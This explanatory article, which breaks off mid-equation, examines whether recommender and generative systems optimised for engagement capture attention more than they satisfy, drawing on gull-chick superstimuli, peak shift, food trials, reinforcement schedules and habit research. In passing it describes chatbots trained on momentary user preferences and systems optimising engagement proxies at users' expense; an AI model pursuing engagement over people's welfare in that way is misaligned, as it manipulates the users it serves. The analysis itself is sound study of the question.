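# Content optimised for engagement: how recommendation and generative systems can capture attention more than they satisfy

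## What the concern is and what it assumes

Content optimised for engagement is writing, music, video or conversation that a computer system selects or makes because people respond strongly to it. Social media feeds have worked this way for years by choosing among things people had already posted. Generative AI can also create new items to get that response. The concern is that a system optimised hard enough for engagement will produce material that people keep consuming but value less than the time they spend on it would suggest.

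A music service could generate a new song for a listener and record whether they play it to the end, skip it after ten seconds or come back the next morning. It could then change something, perhaps the tempo or how early the chorus arrives, and generate another song. The service keeps the change if listeners stay longer and drops it if they leave. Nobody at the company has to know why an earlier chorus keeps people listening or judge whether the songs are good.

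Parts of such a service exist. *Improving AI-generated music with user-guided training* (Singh, Aryasomayajula and colleagues, 2025) describes a small research prototype. A user supplies up to three songs, the model generates a new one that resembles them, and the system records the user's rating and how long they listened. New songs that score better than the closest existing example go into the data for the next round of training. The system also uses listening time to check the ratings, and adjusts a user's input if they give every song the top rating but hardly listen.

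Commercial products have approached the same idea through personalisation. Suno, which sells AI music generation, announced a feature called My Taste in *Introducing v5.5* (2026). When a user presses a button, the feature writes a detailed style description for the next song, which reflects the user's listening and creation habits, according to Suno's help page *My Taste*. It is on by default, though users can edit it or switch it off. Napster (2026) went further in its advertising, promising music "uniquely composed for each listener" in a new app with no record-label catalogue. Composing for a listener's mood is still different from optimising for how long the listener stays.

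One online prediction uses the name "hyperslop" for content generated and optimised for engagement at full scale. In this scenario, a platform connects its generator to an optimiser that adjusts the generator's settings, runs A/B tests (experiments that give two groups of users different versions and compare what they do) and keeps every adjustment that raises engagement. Some of the settings would have ordinary names, such as colour saturation or cuteness, and others would be weights that no one can interpret. There could be a separate optimiser for teenage girls in one country, for any small subculture and, once generation is cheap enough, for any single user. The prediction cites YouTube thumbnails as an early example, because years of testing have favoured staring, open-mouthed faces. It is a guess about where existing tools and incentives lead, and is not based on measurements. It also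 allows that people might open such an app mostly to laugh at it, with a few staying too long.

### Terms

Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, replies, session length and return visits. Playing a song to the end counts as engagement but need not involve much attention. On Yandex Music, a subscription streaming service, the personal stream keeps playing while the listener does something else, so the feedback consists of plays, skips and occasional likes, according to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026).

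Satisfaction is how good people say the content or the time they spent was when asked during or after use, for example by giving a song four stars out of five. A tap on a "like" button is hard to classify as either engagement or satisfaction, because it is recorded behaviour that also expresses an opinion.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes by a standard they would endorse on reflection. A man who enjoys every evening with an app but sleeps badly because of it and has stopped seeing his friends may be satisfied but worse off. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, divide well-being into four facets: cognitive capacity, social health, emotional well-being, and identity and agency. They criticise developers for training current chatbots on what users prefer in the moment and assuming that these preferences track what will benefit users over time.

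That assumption makes engagement a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing they care about. Minutes listened can be a proxy for enjoyment, and enjoyment can in turn be a proxy for welfare. Proxies are unavoidable, and engagement is not a foolish one. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), written partly by people who work on such systems, notes that companies choose engagement signals as indicators of value, while accepting that the signals will not match every value in every case. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, give examples of the mismatch: people reply to a post because it made them angry, click on an item to find out what it is, or watch a video out of temptation. They also point out that some signals, such as an explicit like, are better evidence of value than a click.

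A recommender system is software that chooses and orders existing items for a user. The social media feed is a familiar example, and *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* describes its principle as predicting what people are most likely to engage with. A generative model produces new items. One example is Suno's v6, which Shulman (2026), in *Introducing v6*, announced as the company's best music models so far. Yandex calls its system a "generative recommender", but it counts as a recommender because it generates a sequence of choices among existing tracks. An engagement-tuned generator is a generative model that is trained to raise engagement, or whose outputs are selected to raise it. Most generative models are tuned for other things, or for several things at once.

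"Reward" can mean the pleasure a person gets from something such as a song, or it can mean a training reward, which is a number that developers train a machine-learning system to increase. Chatbot developers often get this number from a reward model. They collect people's ratings of answers, train the reward model to predict such ratings, and then train the chatbot to give answers with high predicted ratings. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) says the reward model is meant to capture what a user would "like". But a person's rating can differ from the pleasure they felt, and the predicted rating can differ from the one they would give. In the music service, the training reward might simply be the number of seconds played. A song playing in an empty kitchen would then count as much as one that made somebody stop washing up to listen.

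### The argument and its tests

The case for concern rests on four premises, and each needs its own evidence.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human responses can be triggered without the benefit they normally track. | People keep going with items that they themselves judge, later or when asked, to be poor value. | Behaviour and considered judgement rise and fall together, even for content under heavy optimisation. |
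| Commercial systems select for the response. | Companies rank, train or test on engagement, and keep changes that raise it when satisfaction falls. | Companies regularly give up engagement for satisfaction when the two conflict. |
| Generation widens the search beyond content that already exists. | Generated items hold the same people longer than the best match from a large catalogue, and further optimisation brings further gains. | The gains level off early, or the catalogue already contains whatever the generator can find. |
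| Users and markets do not correct the result. | People who want to use a service less carry on, and rivals that offer a better use of time fail to win them. | People leave, set limits that hold, or pay for alternatives, and companies change course because of it. |

The idea behind the first row is that a response such as appetite or curiosity is usually a fair guide, because whatever triggers it in ordinary surroundings tends to be worth having. An artificial stimulus can sometimes draw a stronger response than the natural one, which biologists call a supernormal stimulus. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the everyday example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, leaving the host to decide whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping, while still eating, that the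 host will move the bowl out of reach. Either could be true of a guest who empties the bowl, so evidence for the premise has to include something besides consumption, such as what the guest says the next day. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without worrying. The premise is therefore about some content and some people, and it would still hold even if most of what people watch and hear does them good.

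An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University gives the standard account of commercial selection on social media. Companies tune feeds to raise session length, engagement and daily return visits, because these indicate how much attention they can sell to advertisers. But the premise does not depend on advertising, since Yandex Music sells subscriptions and its recommender also learns from plays and skips. The premise does not require a cynical company either. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy, and argue that it can still serve them badly if it infers their preferences from their behaviour.

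Mission statements are therefore weak evidence on this point in either direction. The use of engagement data is not much better, since a company may combine it with surveys or other signals. A company's response to a change that keeps people longer but pleases them less is much stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely see it.

The premise specific to generative AI is that it widens the search for engaging content. A recommender can only serve what somebody has made. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform that chooses from an ocean of content to a host who could "bioengineer chips" for maximum consumption. A generator makes that comparison more literal, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has made a related argument about generated video. There are two reasons to doubt the premise. So much content already exists that a generator may add little to what a good recommender can find. Human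 creators also respond to ranking by studying which thumbnails and openings do well and making more of them, so the stock of content was never fixed. On that view, generation would speed up an existing process, which matters, but less than starting a new one.

A wider search is also not bad in itself. *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences* (2026) describes software that generates three hypotheses about what music an evaluator would find more valuable, composes a piece to test each, and learns from the evaluator's ranking of the pieces. The music service uses much the same loop, but with listening time in place of stated preference. An objection to the service therefore has to be about its target, or how strongly the system optimises for it, rather than about the loop itself.

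Markets ordinarily correct a bad product when customers leave, or when they complain and the company listens. Both happen with AI music. After Suno replaced its older models with v6 in September 2026, many users said they had cancelled, and MusicRadar's *I'm cancelling my subscription* collects their complaints about muffled sound and generic songs. That same month, Spotify brought its Taste Profile to the United States as a beta. TechRadar's *Spotify's Taste Profile must've been a victory* explains that listeners can read Spotify's account of their taste and tell it what they want more or less of, so recommendations no longer depend only on their behaviour.

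These examples are less directly relevant to the premise than they seem. The unhappy Suno customers left because the songs didn't hold their attention enough, whereas the concern is about songs that hold attention too well. The company would see a customer held in that way as a success. Taste Profile lets people change the mix of what they hear, but that doesn't show that anyone uses such a tool to listen less. A better test might be users who delete their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that these are often the people who used the service most. Leaving corrects the problem for them, though late, and a company that tracked only engagement would have had no warning.

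Companies might also correct themselves out of self-interest. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) draws on a workshop with 18 participants from platforms and research institutions. It argues that signals other than engagement could improve outcomes for both platforms and society, but that technical barriers, including the quantity and quality of data, make them hard to use. If that is right, part of the failure to correct is an engineering problem that companies could reduce without changing their goals.

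### Appeal, overconsumption and harm

People who worry about content optimised for engagement tend to shift between three claims without saying so: that the content is very appealing, that people consume more of it than they would choose on reflection, and that it harms them.

An item's appeal is how strongly it draws people compared with the alternatives. A researcher can test it by offering people a generated song and a human one without labels and recording which they pick, finish or rate higher. The number of uploads doesn't measure appeal, because a streaming service can fill up with songs that have almost no listeners. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* rightly separates the enormous rate at which people create AI content from how much that content appeals to anybody. Real appeal is not a fault in itself, since few readers kept up at night by a good detective novel want a worse one.

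Overconsumption means using something more than one would choose to on calm reflection. Long hours alone do not establish it, since a person may be content to play music all day yet wish that forty minutes of short videos had been ten. Better evidence would be a limit that people set for themselves in the morning and override at night, or a willingness to pay to have an app off their phone for a month. It is hard to decide which of a person's conflicting preferences should count. Kleinberg and colleagues treat those of the forward-looking self as the person's actual preferences. That is a reasonable choice, but people also disown pleasures they think undignified, and even a sober survey answer may reflect some guilt as well as considered judgment.

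Harm means that a person's life goes worse than it would have gone without the content. Showing harm requires comparing people who have access with similar people who don't, over a period long enough for changes in sleep, work or friendships to appear. If all four premises are true, they establish overconsumption but not harm. Concluding that there is harm requires the further premise that the extra hours displace something better or do damage themselves, and whether that is true may well differ between a music stream and a chatbot, or between an adult and a child. A guest who eats more chips than he meant to one evening has overconsumed without coming to any significant harm. Harm can also occur without overconsumption. A student who has a chatbot write every essay may see nothing wrong with the arrangement, rate each answer highly and spend very little time with the chatbot, yet never learn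 to write an essay.

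## How artificial stimuli can outdo natural ones

The best-known evidence that an artificial object can draw a stronger response than a natural one comes from gull chicks. An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. Newly hatched chicks peck at the patch, and the parent brings up food for them. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed chicks model heads, each slightly altered, and compared how often the chicks pecked. In their results, published in 1950, some altered models, including one with a long, narrow bill, drew more pecks than a normal head. The chicks pecked most at a thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed end, according to Ross-Smith's *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (2009), although the rod hardly resembled a gull and could not feed them.

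Tinbergen's explanation starts from experiments, reviewed in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948), in which one or two features of an object produce nearly all of an animal's response. He calls these features sign stimuli. A robin defending its territory will attack a bundle of red feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. The effects of these features also add up. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and when Tinbergen's group tested them with models, a pale one that glided smoothly attracted few males. Darkening the model or making it flutter improved it equally well. If an animal responds to the total amount of a few features, somebody can build an object with more of them than any real parent or mate has.

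Birds make a similar mistake with eggs. In the 1950s and 1960s, Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, took about two hundred fake eggs to a gull colony on Terschelling and watched which ones the birds would roll back into the nest. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, spots and colour mattered little, but gulls tried hard to retrieve large, rounded eggs. A biology textbook from Macmillan describes geese retrieving a soccer ball more vigorously than a normal egg. Preferring the biggest round object probably did geese little harm when the biggest ones near their nests were eggs.

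### Later tests on gulls

The gull story became neater as people, including Tinbergen himself, retold it. When he tested which colour of patch chicks prefer, his original data, published in 1948, showed more pecks at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch, though textbooks often cite the experiment as showing a preference for red. Tinbergen later blamed a flaw in his method, because he had presented the red-patched model more often than the others. He adjusted the figures to correct for this but never ran the corrected experiment.

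ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the rest, it again failed to come first, because the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately. When they showed every model equally often, red won. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, although he had no data to support it at the time. A companion essay by ten Cate, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reproduces, documents how the account changed over the years and considers whether Tinbergen's expectations influenced it.

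This criticism applies to the colour of the patch, not to the red rod. Ross-Smith tested the rod on chicks of a related species, the lesser black-backed gull. She hatched them in an incubator so that they had never seen a parent, and counted their pecks over 30 seconds. The rod drew clearly more pecks than an ordinary model head in two tests, but not in a third.

| What the chicks saw besides the rod and the ordinary head | Pecks at the rod | Pecks at the ordinary head |
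|---|---|---|
| A head as it looks from below | 21.7 | 17.1 |
| Heads with one feature of the rod added | 20.9 | 10.4 |
| Heads with three of the rod's four features | 22.0 | 20.1 (difference could be chance) |

The rod's score barely changed between the tests, while the score for the ordinary head nearly doubled from the second test to the third. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many attractive models made the chicks in the third test peck more at everything. An artificial object's advantage over the natural one can therefore depend on what else the animal has just seen.

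Exaggeration also had limits. Chicks pecked 18.6 times at a rod 3 millimetres thick, but 13.3 times at a 1-millimetre rod and 15.7 times at a 12-millimetre rod. In a separate test of chicks taken from nests, flat models appealed to the youngest, while heavier and presumably older chicks pecked more at realistic heads, perhaps because they had learned what their parents looked like.

Biologists still do not know for certain why the rod works or what it exaggerates, even though this is the textbook case and involves a day-old animal and a response that is easy to count. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled the parent's bill as a crouching chick sees it from below, but Ross-Smith's model of that view did no better than the ordinary head. She found some support for the idea that chicks have an inborn preference for food that is thin, red or striped, which the rod matches. She could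 not rule out a third possibility, that the response is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is built.

### Peak shift

An animal can also learn this kind of preference. Suppose a trainer rewards a pigeon for pecking at an orange light and gives it nothing for pecking at a yellower one. The pigeon may then peck most at a light slightly redder than the orange one, although no one has rewarded it for that. Psychologists call this peak shift. Some researchers regard it as essentially the same as a supernormal response, while others distinguish the two because peak shift depends on training and a supernormal response appears without it.

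A simple model shows how it can happen. Let x measure how red the light is, with the rewarded orange at 0 and the unrewarded yellow at −1, and let the strength of the response be

f(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5·exp(−(x+1)²/2)

The first term is the learned tendency to peck, which is highest at 0 and fades in both directions. The second is the learned tendency to hold back, which is half as strong and centred on −1. At the rewarded colour, the response is 1 − 0.5·exp(−0.5), or about 0.70. The response peaks where the slope of f is zero, which gives x = 0.5·(x+1)·exp(−x−0.5). The solution is about 0.29, where the response is about 0.74.

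The peak moves because the first curve is almost flat near its top. A small step towards red barely reduces the pigeon's tendency to peck but sharply reduces its tendency to hold back. Further out, the first curve falls faster and the advantage disappears. The response drops to 0.54 at x = 1 and 0.13 at x = 2.

The gain in this example peaks at about 6 per cent. A company that tested small variations and kept whatever got more response would arrive at the maximum, 0.29, without knowing that either curve existed. The same could happen with a taste that a person acquired last year for a kind of video. But the equation describes only how strongly the pigeon responds, not whether the redder light is better or worse for it than the orange one.

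### Images made to excite neurons

In 2019 two groups used artificial neural networks to make images that would excite cells in the visual system of monkeys. Ponce and colleagues, in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons*, showed a monkey images from a generative network and recorded how fast a neuron fired in response to each. They recombined and altered the codes from which the network had generated the most effective images, used these to make new images, and repeated the process over many rounds. The resulting images often made the neuron fire faster than any of the natural pictures the researchers tried. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a neural network as a model of the visual system rather than to generate images. They adjusted the pixels of each image until the model predicted a strong effect, then showed the results to monkeys.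 Many of the images pushed the activity of the targeted cells beyond the level that natural photographs produced.

Ponce's method closely resembles the loop that would produce an engagement-tuned generator, with a neuron's firing rate in place of watch time. The search can work even when no one knows in advance what the cell responds to. But the two groups measured individual neurons or small clusters in parts of the brain that process vision. A neuron that responds to curved edges will fire rapidly at a picture full of them, but that doesn't mean the monkey enjoys the picture or would choose to keep looking at it. The groups also compared their generated images with a limited set of photographs, so a better natural image may well exist.

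### Ultra-processed food

The closest human parallel comes from food, because researchers can control what people are served and measure how much they leave. In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, Hall and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a research hospital for four weeks. Each person ate ultra-processed food, such as packaged meals and snacks made largely from industrial ingredients, for two weeks and minimally processed food for two weeks, in random order. The researchers served meals matched for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and let people eat as much as they wanted.

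A small trial compared the same people on two diets, one of them ultra-processed. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained about 0.9 kilograms in two weeks, while they lost about the same amount on the other diet. Yet they rated the two diets as similarly pleasant.

Later trials had broadly similar results. Hamano and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with nine overweight men in Japan, who ate about 800 more calories a day on ultra-processed food and chewed it less. Dicken and colleagues (2025) gave 55 adults in England eight weeks of each diet to eat at home, with both diets following national healthy-eating guidelines. Participants lost about 2 per cent of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1 per cent on ultra-processed food. So whether food is ultra-processed matters, but the harm depends a good deal on which ultra-processed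 foods people eat.

The food trials are less clear proof that superstimuli (short for supernormal stimuli) work on humans than is often assumed, because participants rated the diets as equally pleasant. If they ate more ultra-processed food because it tasted better than anything in nature, one might expect them to say that it tasted better. They also ate it faster, and people may eat more soft, calorie-dense food before they feel full. Or they may have wanted more of it without liking it more. Whatever the mechanism, the trials are relevant to the concern about media because they show that a product's design can raise consumption a lot without raising satisfaction.

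### The extension to media

According to an argument published online in 2007, entertainment can outdo natural stimuli in the same way as food. A candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything our ancestors could find, so it triggers tastes that used to be a good guide to nutrition. Manufacturers have a strong incentive to make it tastier but no equally strong incentive to make it healthier, because customers can't taste health. The same reasoning applies to video games, and the examples given include players who died after playing for days without rest. Competition makes the problem worse, since a game that is 5 per cent more addictive than its rivals might take half of their customers.

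Three deaths among millions of players are extreme cases, and they are little evidence of what games do to most people. The argument also assumes that temptation uses up a limited supply of willpower, and psychologists have since had trouble replicating the experiments behind that idea. The part about incentives holds up better, but some readers replied at the time that they refused to buy certain games because they expected to become addicted. If enough customers did the same, a game could lose sales by being too compelling.

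The psychologist Deirdre Barrett argues more broadly in *Supernormal Stimuli* that human instincts developed for a world where the things people needed were rare, and that people can now manufacture exaggerated versions of those things. Her examples include French fries, huge-eyed stuffed animals, television, video games and diatribes about menacing enemies. She is still hopeful, because people, unlike Tinbergen's birds, can recognise what is happening and override the instinct.

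An idea used to explain soft toys, obesity and the wars of the twentieth century may be too broad. Barrett's animal examples are based on experiments, but the comparison with television is an analogy. The analogy may be sound, but the fact that people watch television for hours is not enough to confirm it.

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) simulates the idea. A simple software agent moves around a grid and has five needs arranged in a hierarchy, from food and shelter at the bottom through belonging and esteem to self-actualisation. The agent always works on its lowest unmet need. Each useful square has a salience (how strongly it attracts the agent) and a replenishment rate (how quickly it satisfies the need). The agent remembers the squares it has found and goes back to the most salient one.

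In a supportive grid, the most attractive squares are also the ones that satisfy needs fastest. As a stand-in for social media, Lehman then added squares that were highly attractive but satisfied the need for belonging slowly. The agents preferred these squares and had to stay on them longer to meet that need. By then, a more basic need had often run low again, so they seldom reached the higher needs. Averaged over 40 runs, the agents met fewer of their needs, and the number fell further as Lehman made the new squares less satisfying.

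In a second experiment, an optimiser adjusted the belonging squares to maximise engagement, starting from the supportive grid. At first, engagement and the number of needs met rose together. Then the optimiser increased engagement further by filling the grid with attractive squares that satisfied the agents slowly, and the number of needs met fell. When the optimiser maximised the number of needs met instead, engagement also rose. This suggests that a company could see real benefits early in optimising for engagement and wrongly expect them to continue.

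The simulation shows that the argument is consistent, not that it is true. Lehman built the gap between attraction and satisfaction into the squares, and gave the agents a fixed rule that sends them to the most attractive square, however poorly it satisfied them last time. He says that the results are intuitive given these assumptions, and that Maslow's hierarchy of needs, on which the agents are based, need not be literally true. People can learn from disappointment, as gull chicks seem to learn what a parent looks like. An agent that remembered how long each square took to satisfy it, and used that to choose, would not keep returning to attractive squares that satisfy it slowly.

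### Superstimulus or simply better?

In the gull experiments, the response being studied, its natural trigger and the benefit to the chick are all clear. None of these is settled for a video feed. A clip of strangers shouting at each other might plausibly exaggerate the signs of a conflict that was once worth watching, and a close-up of a tearful face might exaggerate the signs that somebody needs help. But the same feed can also show a man restoring an old chair, and it is hard to name an evolved response whose natural trigger that clip exaggerates. It makes more sense to ask whether a particular feature, such as the staring faces on video thumbnails, is a superstimulus than to apply the term to a whole feed.

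The response may not have to be an evolved one. Through peak shift, a feed could also exaggerate preferences that a viewer has learned, such as a preference for restored chairs. This makes the theory easier to apply but also easier to misuse, since almost anything popular goes a little beyond something people already liked.

People prefer a heated bedroom to a cave and a well-told story to a rambling one because the preferred options are better at what people want them for. The goose responds more strongly to the soccer ball even though the ball is useless as an egg. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to measure the benefit separately from the response, and then change the attractive feature while leaving the rest alone, much as Ross-Smith added white stripes to an otherwise ordinary bill.

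With a video service, this could mean showing two groups the same videos, with plain thumbnails for one group and exaggerated faces for the other. If the second group watches for longer and is just as glad the next day about each hour spent, the faces may have helped people find videos they like. If the group instead wishes it had watched less, the faces are acting more like the red rod. A researcher could also describe both versions to people who have tried them and ask which they want for the coming week. If a viewer chose the plain thumbnails but watched twice as much whenever the exaggerated faces appeared, that would be good evidence of a superstimulus.

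## Operant conditioning and habit in the use of feeds

A supernormal stimulus might explain why one video holds a person's attention, but people also keep going after swiping past a dozen videos they don't care for. A popular explanation is that feeds work like slot machines, which pay out rarely and unpredictably. This explanation draws on research into operant conditioning, a form of learning in which the consequences of a behaviour change how often a person or animal repeats it.

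The American psychologist B. F. Skinner studied operant conditioning by putting a hungry rat or pigeon in a box with a lever or disc that could release food. When food follows a press, the animal presses more often, which psychologists call reinforcement. When the food stops, the animal gradually stops pressing, which they call extinction. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Charles Ferster and Skinner showed that the rule for releasing the food strongly affects how the animal responds. Ratio schedules depend on how many times the animal has responded, and interval schedules on how much time has passed.

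| Schedule | When a response brings a reward | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of responses, such as every twentieth | A pause after each reward, then a fast run |
| Variable ratio | After a number of responses that varies around an average | Fast and steady, with little pausing |
| Fixed interval | At the first response after a set time, such as a minute | Very little after a reward, then faster as the next one comes due |
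| Variable interval | At the first response after a time that varies | Steady but slower |

A slot machine uses something close to a variable-ratio schedule. Unpredictable rewards also slow extinction. An animal that was fed for every press gives up fairly soon after the food stops, while one that was fed only now and then continues for much longer. One likely reason is that the second animal can't easily tell that the food has stopped. If each press has a one in five chance of producing food, ten presses in a row will produce none about 11 per cent of the time.

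### A feed as a schedule of rewards

On a short-video app, the response is the swipe and the reward is a video that the viewer enjoys. If roughly one video in five is good and the viewer can't predict which, more swipes bring more good videos, as on a variable-ratio schedule. Refreshing a page to see whether a friend has replied is more like a variable-interval schedule, because the reply arrives when the friend writes it and checking more often won't bring it sooner. Posting takes more effort, and the reward is other people's likes. Many posts get at least a few likes, so the reward varies mostly in size.

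The comparison with operant conditioning is loosest for the swipe, the response people usually have in mind. A swipe ends the current video and starts the next, so a viewer may be escaping something dull rather than working for something good. Viewers also stop swiping to watch a good video, so fast, steady swiping could mean that the feed is failing. The recommender also changes what it offers as it learns from the viewer, whereas Ferster and Skinner's pigeons could not change the rule for rewards by pecking differently.

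### Prediction errors and dopamine

A simple equation describes how a person or animal might learn what to expect:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the expected reward, r is the reward received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error. After each response, V moves part of the way towards r.

Suppose a good video is worth 1, a dull one is worth 0, and every video is good. If the expected value V starts at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the first video produces an error of 1, but after thirty videos the error has shrunk to about 0.04. If only one video in five is good, V settles near 0.2 and moves around it. Each good video then produces an error of about +0.8, and each dull one an error of about −0.2. These errors cancel out on average but persist however long the person watches.

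This explains why an unpredictable feed can keep surprising people, but not why they keep watching it. The expected reward is only 0.2 in the unpredictable feed, compared with 1 in the reliable one, so anyone who chose by expected reward alone would choose the reliable feed. The slot-machine account works only if surprise itself holds people's attention, or if they are slow to notice when a feed has stopped being worth their time.

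Dopamine seems to have more to do with learning and seeking than with enjoyment, although popular articles often say that each like or good video gives a "dopamine hit", meaning a small dose of pleasure. In experiments on monkeys in the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that the activity of dopamine neurons looked more like a prediction error than a measure of pleasure. The neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly, hardly responded to the juice once a signal had reliably predicted it, and fell below their usual rate when the predicted juice failed to come. In other experiments, rats with almost no dopamine would not look for food but still showed facial signs of enjoying sugar. Researchers have also used prediction errors to study why people enjoy music, but a prediction error calculated from an equation is not a measurement of brain activity.

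### Posting for likes

In the most direct test of reward learning on social media, *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed the timing of about a million posts by 4,168 people. Roughly half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. The researchers hypothesised that people post sooner when their recent posts have received more likes, just as animals press a lever faster when pressing it brings more reward.

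In their model, the net reward from a post is

δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

where R is the number of likes, τ is the time since the last post, C is how much effort the person finds posting, and R̄ is the average reward they have come to expect. Posting again too soon is tiring, which the second term captures. The third term is the cost of waiting, because a person who isn't posting is missing likes. For a given R̄, the net reward is highest when τ equals √(C/R̄), so a person whose average reward quadrupled should wait half as long. The model learns by adjusting the waiting time after each post.

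This model fitted the posting times of about 70 per cent of the Instagram users better than one in which people post at a constant average rate regardless of how many likes they get. When the model estimated that a user's average reward was relatively high, the gap before the next post was shorter by about 18 per cent, or roughly eight hours. On the forums, the gaps were 8 to 18 per cent shorter.

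People might also post more, and get more likes, when they have something good to post, such as holiday photographs. To deal with this problem, researchers ran an experiment in which they decided how many likes each post appeared to get from other users. For 25 minutes, 176 people posted memes as often as they wanted on a site built to resemble social media. They waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when each one earned 0 to 9 likes than when it earned 10 to 19.

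Likes therefore seem to affect how often people post, though not dramatically. But a person who watches videos all evening without posting receives no likes, so these results can't explain why they keep watching. Lindström and colleagues also say that their data don't show whether heavy use is addictive or what happens in the brain.

### When habit takes over

People can also keep doing something after the reward has stopped mattering much to them. A habit forms when a person repeats an action so often in the same setting that the setting triggers the action. Someone who always opens Instagram on the sofa may start to open it there without deciding to.

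Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, reanalysed the Instagram data, separating occasional posters from frequent ones. Likes shortened the wait before the next post mainly for occasional posters. This comparison is weak on its own because frequent posters have short waits by definition. Anderson and Wood therefore followed Facebook users as they posted, and measured habit partly by asking how automatic posting felt. Likes and comments again led people with weak habits to post sooner, but had no such effect on people with strong habits.

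They also looked at a 2007 change to Facebook that made users' own posts and those of their friends more prominent. Occasional posters then posted more, but the new layout disrupted frequent posters. An earlier review by Anderson and Wood (2021) reports that a 2008 redesign likewise impeded only frequent users. If these people had been posting for the reactions, a design that made reactions easier to get should have encouraged them. Habitual posters said they cared about others' reactions and predicted, apparently wrongly, that such a change would make them post more.

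Reward and habit can operate together. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) compared seven models of how 2,696 Twitter users timed their posts. The best models combined learning from likes with a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace, and they fitted the data better than Lindström's model. People who posted more often relied more on habit, but there was no clear evidence that they learned from likes more slowly overall. The balance between habit and reward had no detectable relationship with how happy people said they were.

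Evidence about scrolling is scarcer. *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, a dissertation on Twitter, reports an experiment in which 320 people scrolled through selected tweets. Less habitual scrollers tended to spend longer on an especially interesting tweet, while habitual scrollers were relatively unaffected by how interesting the tweets were. If the same is true of video, generating better content might do little to hold the heaviest users, because they aren't staying mainly for the content. Their long hours would also be especially poor evidence that they value what they watch.

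### Machine gambling

The prize may matter less to slot machine players than the popular comparison between feeds and slot machines suggests. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years talking to gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many heavy players told her that they weren't really playing to win. They wanted to stay in the "machine zone", a state of absorption in which they stopped noticing time, money and other people. A big win could even be unwelcome because it interrupted the rhythm.

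In Schüll's account, the gambling industry designed machines to protect the rhythm of play. Buttons replaced levers and credits replaced coins, so players could bet faster and had fewer reasons to stop. Newer machines let people bet on many lines at once, and often presented payouts smaller than the bet as wins. Companies tracked how long people played and used this as a measure of success.

Much of this also applies to feeds. A person usually scrolls alone, each swipe immediately brings something new, and an endless page removes the points where they might have stopped. Feeds don't take money with every swipe, which makes them less dangerous financially than slot machines, but also means that nobody has to stop because they have run out of money. Schüll's account is better evidence about heavy gamblers than about all players, and people who fall into a similar trance may be a small minority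 of feed users. Her account does offer a different reason to take the slot-machine comparison seriously, which is that a feed's speed and continuity could keep people scrolling even if they rarely looked forward to the next video.

### Habit or addiction?

Clinicians typically look beyond frequent use for signs of addiction such as cravings, distress at having to stop, difficulty controlling use, and continued use despite harm. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) summarises a survey of 380 American adults who use Instagram, conducted by the psychologists who did the Facebook research. Of those surveyed, 18 per cent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2 per cent had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction.

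The psychologists suspect that news coverage contributes to the gap. Over three years, they found 4,383 American news articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In an experiment with another 824 users, those who first thought of their own use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and Instagram more.

This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but not to dismiss the people who used it about themselves. Some may have meant only that they used Instagram more than they wanted to, which can be true of a habit. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María notes that the survey participants averaged 44 years old, so the results may not apply to teenagers. Esther Rincón, who researches psychology and technology,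 says in the same article that the main diagnostic manuals contain no diagnosis of social media addiction, which makes it hard to say what counts as one, but that clinics do see very serious cases.

### An economic model of short-video use

Economists use a broader definition that doesn't require symptoms. In the theory that Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, a good is addictive if having consumed more of it in the past makes a person want more of it now. Past use builds up a stock, S, which fades over time:

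S(t+1) = (1 − δ)S(t) + C(t)

Here C is current consumption and δ is now the rate at which the stock fades. A person who stops for long enough loses most of the stock and, with it, most of the extra demand.

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, applied this idea to records of what people watched. They estimated the value of a video to a viewer as

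p = aC − ½bC² + wCT

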